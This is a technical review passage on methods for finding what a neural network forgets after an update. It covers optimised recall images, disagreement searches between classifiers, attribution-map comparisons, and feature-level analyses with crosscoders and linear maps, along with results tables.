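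Chaudhry and colleagues contrast their objective with the class-score ascent of Simonyan and colleagues, which finds typical features of a class instead of vulnerable ones. In a plot of the network's features for handwritten digits, the anchors lay near the edges of their classes. Chaudhry and colleagues think this explains why anchors help more than extra photographs, which can lie anywhere in a class. The penalty may partly explain the anchors' position, since it pulls each one towards the average of all the classes in the task, which probably lies between the classes.

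### Automatic Recall Machines

Ji, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Recall Machines*, dispense with both stored examples and a generator, and search directly for the images on which an old and a new version of the network differ most. They derive this search from a definition of not forgetting. After training on a batch, the new model should give the same output as the old one for every possible input, except inputs that either model assigns to one of the classes in the batch. For all other inputs, this is the same as requiring

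maxₓ D(P_new(x), P_old(x)) = 0

because if the largest divergence is zero, all the others are zero too. The best weights therefore minimise the loss on the batch plus this maximum. Ji and colleagues approximate this by finding inputs with a large divergence and training the new model to reproduce the old outputs on them.

The exception for current classes matters because some predictions are supposed to change. Suppose a digit classifier that knows 0 and 1 is now learning 2. The old version may label a handwritten 2 as 0, so the divergence is large once the new version labels it correctly. Replaying the old answer would undo the learning. To avoid such images, the search maximises

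D(P_new(x), P_old(x)) − λ₁ log P_old(y|x) − λ₂ log P_new(y|x)

averaged over the classes y in the current batch. The last two terms are large when both versions consider the current classes unlikely. Removing them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.4 to 22.8 per cent. Further terms reward variety among the images and confident old predictions, and penalise rough or extreme pixels.

Each training step works as follows.

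1. Update the weights on a batch of ten new photographs.
2. Copy photographs from the batch, with repetition, to use as starting images. There are 100 of them in the CIFAR-10 tests.
3. Change these copies by ten steps of gradient ascent on the objective.
4. Train the network to give the changed images, and the new photographs, the outputs that the old version gives them.

At the end of each task, the current weights replace the saved ones. The two sets are therefore identical when the next task starts, and there is nothing to recall until training on a new batch changes the current weights.

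The method isn't guaranteed to prevent all forgetting, because the short search may miss the worst input and correcting one prediction can disturb another.

### What the 2020 results showed

Ji and colleagues report both accuracy and forgetting. Let a(l, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task l. After T tasks, forgetting is

F = Σⱼ [ max over l < T of a(l, j) − a(T, j) ] / (T − 1)

where the sum runs over every task except the last. If accuracy on one task once reached 90 per cent and ends at 20, that task contributes 70 points to the average.

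The comparison included adaptive DeepInversion, which also generates images from a saved network but is meant to represent all the old classes. MiniImageNet is a set of small ImageNet photographs in 100 classes. The networks were trained on each dataset one group of classes at a time, and had to classify test images without information about which group they belonged to.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 forgetting | MiniImageNet accuracy (%) | MNIST digits accuracy (%) |
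|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.0 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Replay of stored images (100 photographs or 50 digits) | 22.4 | 66.2 | 4.2 | 62.8 |
| Generator with Maximally Interfered Retrieval | 15.3 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 82.1 |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | 24.8 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 55.4 |
| Automatic Recall Machines | 26.4 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 56.3 |
| All classes mixed together | 55.2 | – | 25.2 | 87.1 |

On photographs, the recalled images did better than the small sets of stored ones. Their lead over adaptive DeepInversion on CIFAR-10 was 1.6 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. On handwritten digits, 50 stored images did better than the recalled ones, and a generator did better still, probably because digits are easy to generate.

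The new method also had two advantages in the comparison with stored photographs. It replayed 100 images at each step on CIFAR-10, while the stored-image methods replayed ten, and its saved network took up 4.38 megabytes, compared with 0.31 for the 100 photographs. Storing 200 photographs raised accuracy with random replay to 27.5 per cent, slightly above the 26.4 per cent from recalled images. The case for the method is strongest where keeping the old photographs is not allowed.

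Low forgetting can also hide a failure to learn. When Ji and colleagues ran the recall steps twice per batch, forgetting on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.57 points, but accuracy dropped to 17.5 per cent. Preserving the first task kept the network from learning the others well.

### Recalled images that look like the new class

The recalled digits resembled the old classes whose labels they received, but the recalled CIFAR-10 photographs looked like the new photographs the search started from, with some noise added. If the search starts from a horse and the old network labels the result a cat, a person still sees a horse. The image is in effect an adversarial example, so a change objective has the same legibility problem as ordinary activation maximisation.

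Starting from random noise didn't solve this. It lowered accuracy to 16.0 per cent, barely above the result with no protection.

Ji and colleagues argue that the images reinforce the old classes even though people can't recognise them. They compared the weight change that each recalled image would cause with the changes caused by real photographs. On CIFAR-10, when they labelled each recalled image with a single class, the correlation was 0.36 with photographs of the old class and 0.03 with photographs of the class in the starting image. When they instead used the old network's full list of probabilities, as the method does in training, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.03, so much of the apparent match came from the single-class labels. On MiniImageNet, the correlation with the old class was still 0.40 with the full probabilities, which is better evidence for their argument.

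An analyst can't tell from such an image which visible feature the network has forgotten. The image may still be useful for replay, and the size of the change measures a real difference between the two networks.

### Images on which two networks disagree

The same objective applies to any two networks, whether or not one is an update of the other. An easier alternative is to run activation maximisation on one network and test the result on the other. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, did this with an image generator feeding the first network. For each of ten classes, they found images that activated the class output and measured the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions on them.

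Gu and Tresp used the test to compare learning with memorising. Networks trained on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs gave almost the same predictions on these images, even when their designs differed. The predictions of networks trained on randomly assigned labels differed greatly, although these networks also matched every label in their training set. Gu and Tresp conclude that networks all learn in the same way but can memorise in many different ways.

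That conclusion is too broad, because the test covers only images that one network scores highly. In the unit-circle example, the old network's best image, (0.894, 0.447), loses 0.447 of its score after the update, less than half of the largest possible loss. The new network's best image, (1, 0), scores 2 before and after the update, so a test that started from the new network would show no change.

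Searching for disagreement directly can reveal differences between very accurate networks. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, look for an image that network A labels 3 and network B labels 7. In its simplest form, their objective is

maximise min { P_A(3|x), P_B(7|x) }

The objective is the smaller of the two probabilities, so it is high only when both are high. If one probability is 0.99 and the other 0.1, the objective is only 0.1. The search starts from noise, and at least one network must misclassify any image it finds, since they can't both be right. The search needs no label, which is an advantage over adversarial examples, where the researcher has to assume that the true label stays the same.

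Golan and colleagues applied this to nine digit classifiers and seven classifiers of small photographs. For pairs of ordinary classifiers, the images were meaningless to people. Training one digit classifier on pictures that weren't digits didn't prevent this. When one network in the pair had also learned to model how digits look, the image was usually a readable digit that matched that network's answer.

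Thirty people then judged 720 of these digit images, along with 100 ordinary test digits. A model that learned a separate generator for each digit predicted people's answers best overall, although ordinary classifiers did better on the test digits alone. So images synthesised to make networks disagree can reveal differences that don't show up on ordinary test images, but results on them don't predict which network is closer to people on ordinary images. An ordinary classifier is still an ordinary classifier after an update, and the images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed looked like noise.

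### Making the disagreement readable

An image generator can help here, as it does with class scores. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, maximise the difference between two classifiers' probabilities for one class:

maximise P_f(y|G(z)) − P_g(y|G(z))

G is Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. The search adjusts z, which consists of the initial noise and the numerical form of the prompt, which may differ at each denoising step. The search begins with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name.

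In one comparison, Augustin and colleagues used a classifier trained on ImageNet and a version of CLIP that chooses the class whose name best matches the image. The search found waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge", and ordinary spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". These errors suggest that CLIP responds to parts of the class name without combining them correctly. The researchers then retrieved real photographs of the same subjects from a large web collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes.

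Another comparison was between a vision transformer and an adversarially trained (robust) version of it. Images optimised to raise the robust network's confidence and lower the ordinary network's kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. This agrees with earlier evidence that robust networks rely more on shape. A different pair of classifiers disagreed about an empty wine glass, which one labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine". Both were wrong, so a disagreement doesn't show which network to trust.

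If f and g are the old and new versions of a classifier, this search could produce readable pictures of what an update has damaged. As with class scores, the generator limits what the search can find and may add details of its own. Checking the result on real photographs, as Augustin and colleagues did, deals with the added details but doesn't reveal changes that the generator kept the search from finding.

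### When the answers agree but the reasons differ

In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) object that the inputs on which two versions of a model disagree may be few and hard to describe, especially after a small update. They instead compare the two versions' counterfactual explanations on inputs that both classify correctly.

The unit-circle example shows what this can add. Suppose a positive score means "accept". The input (1, 0) scores 2 under both the old version, 2a + b, and the new one, 2a, so a change objective measures no difference there. But the nearest input with a score of zero is (0.2, −0.4) for the old version and (0, 0) for the new one. The old counterfactual changes both features, while the new one changes only a, which shows that b no longer affects the score.

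For linear classifiers, Artelt and colleagues prove that the directions of the two counterfactuals determine the angle between the old and new weights. They also propose searching for the inputs where the counterfactuals differ most, which is a kind of change objective. They use the gradient of each model's score as a substitute for the counterfactuals, which take a lot of computation.

In one experiment, a model of house prices was trained on areas with low levels of nitrogen oxides, then retrained on all areas. The counterfactuals changed almost only in the pollution feature, as they should have. This data had 13 meaningful features, but for photographs, comparing the nearest counterfactuals may just mean comparing two adversarial patterns of noise.

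Their objection applies fully only to a search for changes in the final answer. A search that compares probabilities also detects a fall from 99 to 60 per cent that leaves the answer the same. But neither search can find a change in reasoning that leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input it tries, though counterfactuals sometimes can.

### Searching among real inputs

Some recent work searches existing collections of inputs for changed predictions, which avoids the unreadable images that optimisation can produce. The simplest method is to compare the answers before and after an update, one input at a time. If an update corrects the answers for 50 test photographs and introduces errors on 50 others, accuracy stays the same although 100 answers have changed. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks such recoveries and regressions across successive revisions of language-model prompts,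 and reports the total amount of change separately from the change in accuracy.

For generators, the hard part is describing the inputs on which two models differ. *PromptSplit* (2026) looks for groups of prompts on which models disagree, and compares three text-to-image models on 30,000 photograph captions. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes the differences in words, pairing a visual feature that one model produces more often, such as flames, with the kind of prompt that triggers it, such as prompts about strong emotions.

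Changes can also show up on inputs unrelated to the behaviour in question. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a language model gives possible next words before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Small differences in these scores revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. An analyst with no photographs of an old class might therefore learn something from how the update changed that class's score on other photographs, though this may not work for images as it does for text.

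For the digit classifier, the analyst could sort a public collection of handwritten zeros by how much the update lowered the probability of 0. The top-ranked zeros are readable, and they show where the update damaged predictions on real inputs. If they all have a gap in the ring, for example, the analyst can test whether closing it restores the prediction.

A readable example of a change doesn't explain what caused it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that an explanation of an update should connect the change in behaviour to the training that produced it. In a case study of a language model that became less safe after fine-tuning, the paper takes one changed response and ranks the fine-tuning examples by how closely each one's effect on the weights matches the response's. Most of the ten highest-ranked examples shared the response's pattern of delaying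 action in an urgent situation. The paper notes that similarity alone doesn't show that the examples support the response.

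## Explaining forgetting through attribution maps and internal features

Sorting real zeros by how much their predictions changed shows where an update did damage. To find out why, an analyst can run the same photographs through the saved copy and the updated version and compare what happens inside each network. *Visual Analytics on Network Forgetting for Task-Incremental Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowledgeDrift, an interactive tool for this purpose. It collects the photographs that a network classified correctly just after learning a task but misclassifies later. The analyst can look for patterns in these photographs and check how closely each filter's output still tracks the correct label.

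### Finding the layers that changed

*Explaining How Deep Neural Networks Forget by Deep Visualization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) automates a comparison of attribution maps with a tool called the Catastrophic Forgetting Dissector. The tool examines the five blocks of layers in a ResNet-50, using one photograph at a time.

1. Make a map for every channel in a block. The tool replaces small patches of the photograph and records which of them support the activation and which reduce it.
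2. In the old network, keep the map in each block that best matches an outline of the object drawn by a person.
3. In the new network, find the map in the same block that best matches the old one. The search covers all channels, because a channel that detected eyes before the update may detect faces afterwards.
4. Compute how far the two maps overlap, and pick the block where the overlap falls most steeply compared with the block before.

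The overlap of two regions A and B is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two maps each cover 100 pixels and share 60, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. The tool looks for the steepest drop in overlap rather than the lowest value because later blocks build on earlier ones, so a change in the first block affects all the others.

The ResNet-50 was part of a system that writes captions for photographs. After training on 19 object classes, the system learned five more, one at a time. For photographs from 12 of the original classes, the overlap always fell most steeply at the third block. In one photograph of a bird, it fell from 0.642 in the second block to 0.388 in the third.

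The best match with the human outlines, however, hardly changed between versions. An analyst who checked only whether some part of the network still responded to the object would not have noticed that the captions had become much worse. A photograph of a cat on a bed, for example, now got the caption "a person is standing in an orange room".

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues then repeated the training with the first two blocks frozen. The CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, rose from 4.9 to 9.5 for old classes and from 17.9 to 26.1 for new ones. This only weakly supports the diagnosis, because freezing any single block also raised the old-class score, to between 6.8 and 7.9. An earlier version of the work, *Dissecting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning by Deep Visualization* (2020), recommended freezing the damaged third block, which also helped.

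Unlike an optimised class image, the Dissector shows which layer an update changed. It doesn't identify the feature that changed, but its developers say that was not their aim.

### Training a network to keep its reasons

Attribution maps can also become part of the training. Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, started from ordinary replay of stored photographs. With each photograph they also stored the map that the network produced just after learning that class. Later training adds a penalty for changing the map:

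L = average over stored photographs of ‖M_now(x) − M_stored(x)‖₁

The subscript 1 means the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences. If a four-cell map changes from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0), the penalty is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

Most of the tests used Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM gives each channel k in a late layer a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel's activations Aₖ, and computes

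M = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

For a ResNet-18, this gives a 7 by 7 map that takes up only 196 bytes. The journal version of *Remembering for the Right Reasons* lists the accuracy after the last group of classes, with and without the penalty. In the table, iTAML is a stronger replay method, and TOPIC is designed to learn classes from a few photographs.

| Classes | Method | Without penalty (%) | With penalty (%) |
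|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 groups | Simple replay | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 groups | iTAML | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, 10 groups | Simple replay | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, 10 groups | iTAML | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| 200 species of bird, 11 groups | Simple replay | 19.8 | 23.6 |
| 200 species of bird, 11 groups | TOPIC | 26.2 | 29.2 |

The gain for simple replay on CIFAR-100 is about as large as the variation between runs, but the other gains are clearer. They show that keeping the maps stable reduces forgetting, though not necessarily because the network keeps relying on the same evidence. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of activations, so the penalty also keeps the activations from drifting, which might reduce forgetting regardless of what the map shows.

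Ebrahimi and colleagues also checked how often the brightest point of each map fell on the bird. The penalty raised this rate from 54.0 to 58.5 per cent with simple replay, and from 72.7 to 74.2 per cent with TOPIC. But the amount TOPIC lost on earlier groups as it learned later ones also grew, from 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the penalty did not make the maps more stable in every respect.

The stored map comes from the network, not from a person who knows where the bird is. If the network first recognised a gull by the sea behind it, the penalty preserves that mistake. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) raises the related objection that any method that takes its target maps from a changing model risks a "drift loop", in which the targets inherit the model's drift. The paper instead uses concept-based targets that don't depend on the learning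 model.

An attribution map of a real photograph can show that the network has stopped using the bird's head and now uses the branch, which is hard to infer from an optimised image. But the map shows only where the evidence is, so it could still highlight the head after the network switches from the shape of the beak to the colour of the feathers.

### Similar accuracy with different maps

Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2024), in *Drifting explanations in continual learning*, chose a different standard of comparison. Their protocol, CLEX, compares a continually trained model with an offline model of the same design, trained on all the classes together. Two attribution methods, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, give each input value a positive or negative contribution to a class. CLEX keeps the positive contributions, S for the continual model and J for the offline one, and calculates the explanation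 drift over K input values:

ED = (1/K) (Σ S − Σ J)²

ED compares only the totals, so it is still zero if all the evidence moves from the top left corner of an image to the bottom right. A second version therefore rescales the maps, averages the contributions over small neighbourhoods, and compares the neighbourhoods one by one.

When Cossu and colleagues trained a network on successive pairs of handwritten digits without protection against forgetting, its maps for images of 0 and 1 showed the strongest evidence for 8 and 9, the last digits it had learned. Replay brought the maps closer to the offline model's in most cases, but higher accuracy did not guarantee closer maps. On CIFAR-10 photographs, replay raised accuracy from 19 to 51 per cent, but the neighbourhood drift measured with DeepLIFT for the first class also rose, from 0.22 to 0.38.

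The mismatch was clearest for recordings of spoken words. All four networks in the table used replay, and the drift is again the neighbourhood version, computed with DeepLIFT.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Drift, first class | Drift, second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a fully trained recurrent network | 90 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Echo-state network | 94 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random oscillators network | 93 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
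| One-dimensional convolutional network | 92 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The echo-state and oscillator networks keep their random recurrent weights fixed and train only the output, so fewer of their weights can drift. The LSTM is only slightly less accurate than these networks, but the distance between its explanations and those of its offline counterpart is several times larger.

Cossu and colleagues conclude that accuracy can't be used to measure the quality of an explanation. Some of the drift may be unrelated to forgetting, though, because, as they acknowledge, models that reach similar accuracy in different ways can learn different representations even outside continual learning. Comparing two offline models trained from different random starting weights would show how much difference to expect without forgetting.

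### Two faults behind the same score

Attribution maps for a class and optimised class images both depend on the class score, and this limits what either can reveal about forgetting. Suppose an image is a point (a, b) on the unit circle and the score for the digit 0 is 2r + b, where r is the activation of an internal ring detector that equals a. After an update, the score is just b. There are two ways this could have happened:

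- The detector has gone, so r is 0 for every image.
- The detector still works, but the weight that the output gives it has dropped from 2 to 0.

The two updated classifiers have identical scores for every image, so they have the same best image, (0, 1), and the same gradient at every pixel. If their other class scores also match, searching for the input whose prediction changed most can't distinguish them either. Retraining only the last layer on some old photographs restores the score 2a + b in the second case but not in the first, where the layer below no longer encodes a.

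Continual learning experiments suggest that much of the knowledge that looks erased is only inaccessible. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on successive groups of CIFAR-100 classes, with no protection against forgetting, until its accuracy on old classes fell to zero. Retraining only the last layer recovered 75.7 per cent of the original accuracy. New linear classifiers attached to earlier layers did as well as before the later training, or slightly better, so the damage was concentrated near the output.

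### Features that fade or rotate

To describe what happens to a single feature, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, treat it as a direction in activation space. They write a layer's activations for input x as a sum over features:

a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in the input, and the vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer represents that feature. Training on a new task can rotate φᵢ or change its length, and the feature fades when φᵢ gets shorter.

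A layer often represents more features than it has neurons, so their vectors overlap. The allocated capacity of a feature measures how much of its representation it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i. Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If one rotates until the angle is 60 degrees, φᵢ·φⱼ becomes 0.5 and both capacities drop to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one of them then fades to half its length, its own capacity falls to 0.5, while the other's rises to 0.94. At right angles, fading would not have reduced the capacity at all until the feature vanished. Masip and colleagues argue that later layers can't recover lost capacity, because the feature's signal is now mixed with signals from others. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) also found that overlap alone does not determine how much a network forgets, and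 that the strength of the representation matters.

A feature can keep its full capacity and still become useless to the rest of the network. Suppose the next layer reads a feature with the weights (1, 0), and training rotates the feature from (1, 0) to (0, 1), at right angles to all the other features. The next layer now reads 0 from it. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. Changing the weights to (0, 1) would correct it completely.

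They studied both problems in a small model that represents 80 known features in 20 dimensions and learns five tasks in turn. Features that don't occur in a new task receive no updates and are preserved, unless training also shrinks all weights. Features that occur in the new task without helping to solve it are the most vulnerable. When half of the features overlapped between tasks and their roles partly agreed, the model lost 26 per cent of its accuracy on old tasks, but only 12 per cent when a newly fitted readout replaced the old one. When tasks shared all their features and used them in the same way, the loss was 21 per cent with the old readout and almost nothing with a new one, because the features had become stronger and the old readout no longer matched them. Forgetting can thus occur even when a layer represents its knowledge better than before.

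In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on five successive pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and told it which pair each test image came from. They then trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes several versions of a network with one shared list of features. Each version has its own decoder with a vector for every feature, so an analyst can follow one feature's vector from task to task. The crosscoder had 192 features and used six at a time.

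For each task, they tracked the five features that were most predictive and that the output relied on most. As accuracy fell, the overlap between features stayed largely stable, but their vectors became shorter. One of the most important features for telling dogs from trucks responded to background areas, which an accuracy figure would not have shown.

To test whether misalignment caused the forgetting, Masip and colleagues built a new output from the current feature vectors, giving each its original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task, which shares features with the second, but improved it only slightly on the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause in this network. When they trained the network without indicating which pair an image came from, features faded less and their overlap increased more.

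The repair test put faded features at a disadvantage because the new output multiplied the activations by the same shortened vectors. Halving a vector's length therefore cut the feature's contribution to a quarter. A retrained output could compensate with larger weights if the feature did not overlap too much with others. The result therefore doesn't prove that the information was lost, and it is compatible with the large recovery in the ResNet-18, where retraining set the weights. Masip and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the experiment was small and a different crosscoder might find different features.

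### Lost or only hidden

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, measured how much of this finer detail an analyst can recover. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations just after it learned a task, which gave them a fixed list of features for that task. After the network had undergone later training, they ran the old photographs through it again and encoded the new activations with the same autoencoder. They counted a feature as active if its activation exceeded its original average on at least 5 per cent of the photographs.

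If all the features have merely rotated, this comparison makes them look deleted. Filus and colleagues therefore also fitted a linear map that turns the new activations h_new back into the old ones, h_old:

minimise over W and b the average of ‖W h_new(x) + b − h_old(x)‖²

They fitted the map on old training photographs and applied it to old test photographs. Each feature that was active originally could then end up in one of these groups:

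| Group | What happens after later training |
|---|---|
| Retained | The feature is still active |
| Seemingly deleted | The feature is no longer active |
| Recovered | A seemingly deleted feature becomes active again after the linear map |
| Decodable | It stays inactive, but a linear classifier can predict from the new activations when it used to be active |
| Lost | The map doesn't recover it and the classifier can't predict it |

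The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on three sequences of classes: CIFAR-10 in two groups of five, 40 classes from Tiny-ImageNet in two groups of 20, and all 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes in ten groups of 20. They compared plain training with three methods for reducing forgetting. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to preserve its old outputs on the new photographs. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. DER++ replays stored photographs together with the network's earlier outputs for them. The accuracies for the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes were as follows:

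| Training | First group, before the second (%) | First group, afterwards (%) | Second group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.3 | 66.9 | 96.4 |
| LwF | 91.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 |
| EWC | 72.3 | 46.1 | 89.0 |
| DER++ | 93.4 | 85.6 | 96.5 |

Plain training and EWC had the largest shares of seemingly deleted features. The linear map recovered many of them, and almost none remained deleted for LwF on the two Tiny-ImageNet groups. The map also restored most of the accuracy of classifiers that Filus and colleagues had trained on the old activations. Recovery was incomplete for every method except LwF, and it slowly declined over ten groups of classes for plain training and DER++.

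EWC forgot far more than DER++ according to the table, but it preserved more detail, since its inactive features were easier to predict from the new activations. Filus and colleagues suggest that DER++ preserves the old outputs better than the internal features behind them.

No feature met Filus and colleagues' definition of lost, but that definition is very strict because it requires an F1 score of exactly zero. F1 combines precision and recall, and it is above zero whenever the classifier correctly predicts even one positive. If a feature is active in 20 per cent of photographs, a classifier that always predicts "active" scores 0.33 without using any information. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a very low score may be only marginally recoverable, and they also report balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50 per cent. They provide much stronger evidence that much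 of the information returns than that none was lost.

Recovering information about the old classes does not always show that the network remembered it. A network that had never seen those classes would still detect edges, colours and textures, and a linear map might reconstruct some of the old features from these. Retraining the last layer can mislead in the same way. An analyst can check this by running the same procedure on a network never trained on the old classes and seeing how much less it recovers.

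### What a changed class image leaves open

If the optimised image for 0 shows fragments instead of a closed ring, an analyst can't tell from the image alone whether the network has lost its ring detector or the output no longer depends on it. The difference matters in practice because retraining the last layer is easy, while relearning a feature may require many photographs.

If some zeros are available, the analyst can retrain only the last layer and optimise the class score again. If the ring returned, that would suggest that the layers below still detect it. The analyst could also optimise a direction inside the network, but the old direction v may now represent something else. With the linear map of Filus and colleagues, the analyst can instead maximise v·(W h_new(x) + b) to find whatever in the new network corresponds to the old feature. None of these studies tried this, and an optimised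 image might exploit errors in the map, which was fitted only to photographs.

A network's internal representations can change without the network forgetting earlier tasks. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that replay preserved performance on earlier tasks even though the representations kept drifting. Holding an old representation in place reduced the drift but made later tasks harder to learn.

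### Old photographs and linear readouts

Methods that use real inputs need data that is often unavailable in continual learning. The Dissector needs old photographs with outlines of the objects, and CLEX needs the whole training set for its offline model. The crosscoder and the linear map need activations for photographs from old tasks. Optimising a class image requires only the saved weights. Synthesised images could replace the photographs, but networks often represent synthesised and real images differently, so a map fitted to one may fail on the other.

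The internal methods also assume that a weighted sum of activations can read out each feature. Suppose two activations, p and q, are each 0 or 1, and a feature is present when exactly one of them is 1. Together they determine the feature, but the best linear classifier gets only three of the four combinations right, so an analyst using linear methods would wrongly conclude that some of the information was lost. Filus and colleagues tried a simple non-linear map and found no significant improvement, so this is less of a concern for their networks. The assumption is also realistic in the last hidden layer, because the classifier's output is a linear function of that layer's activations and can't use information in any other form.
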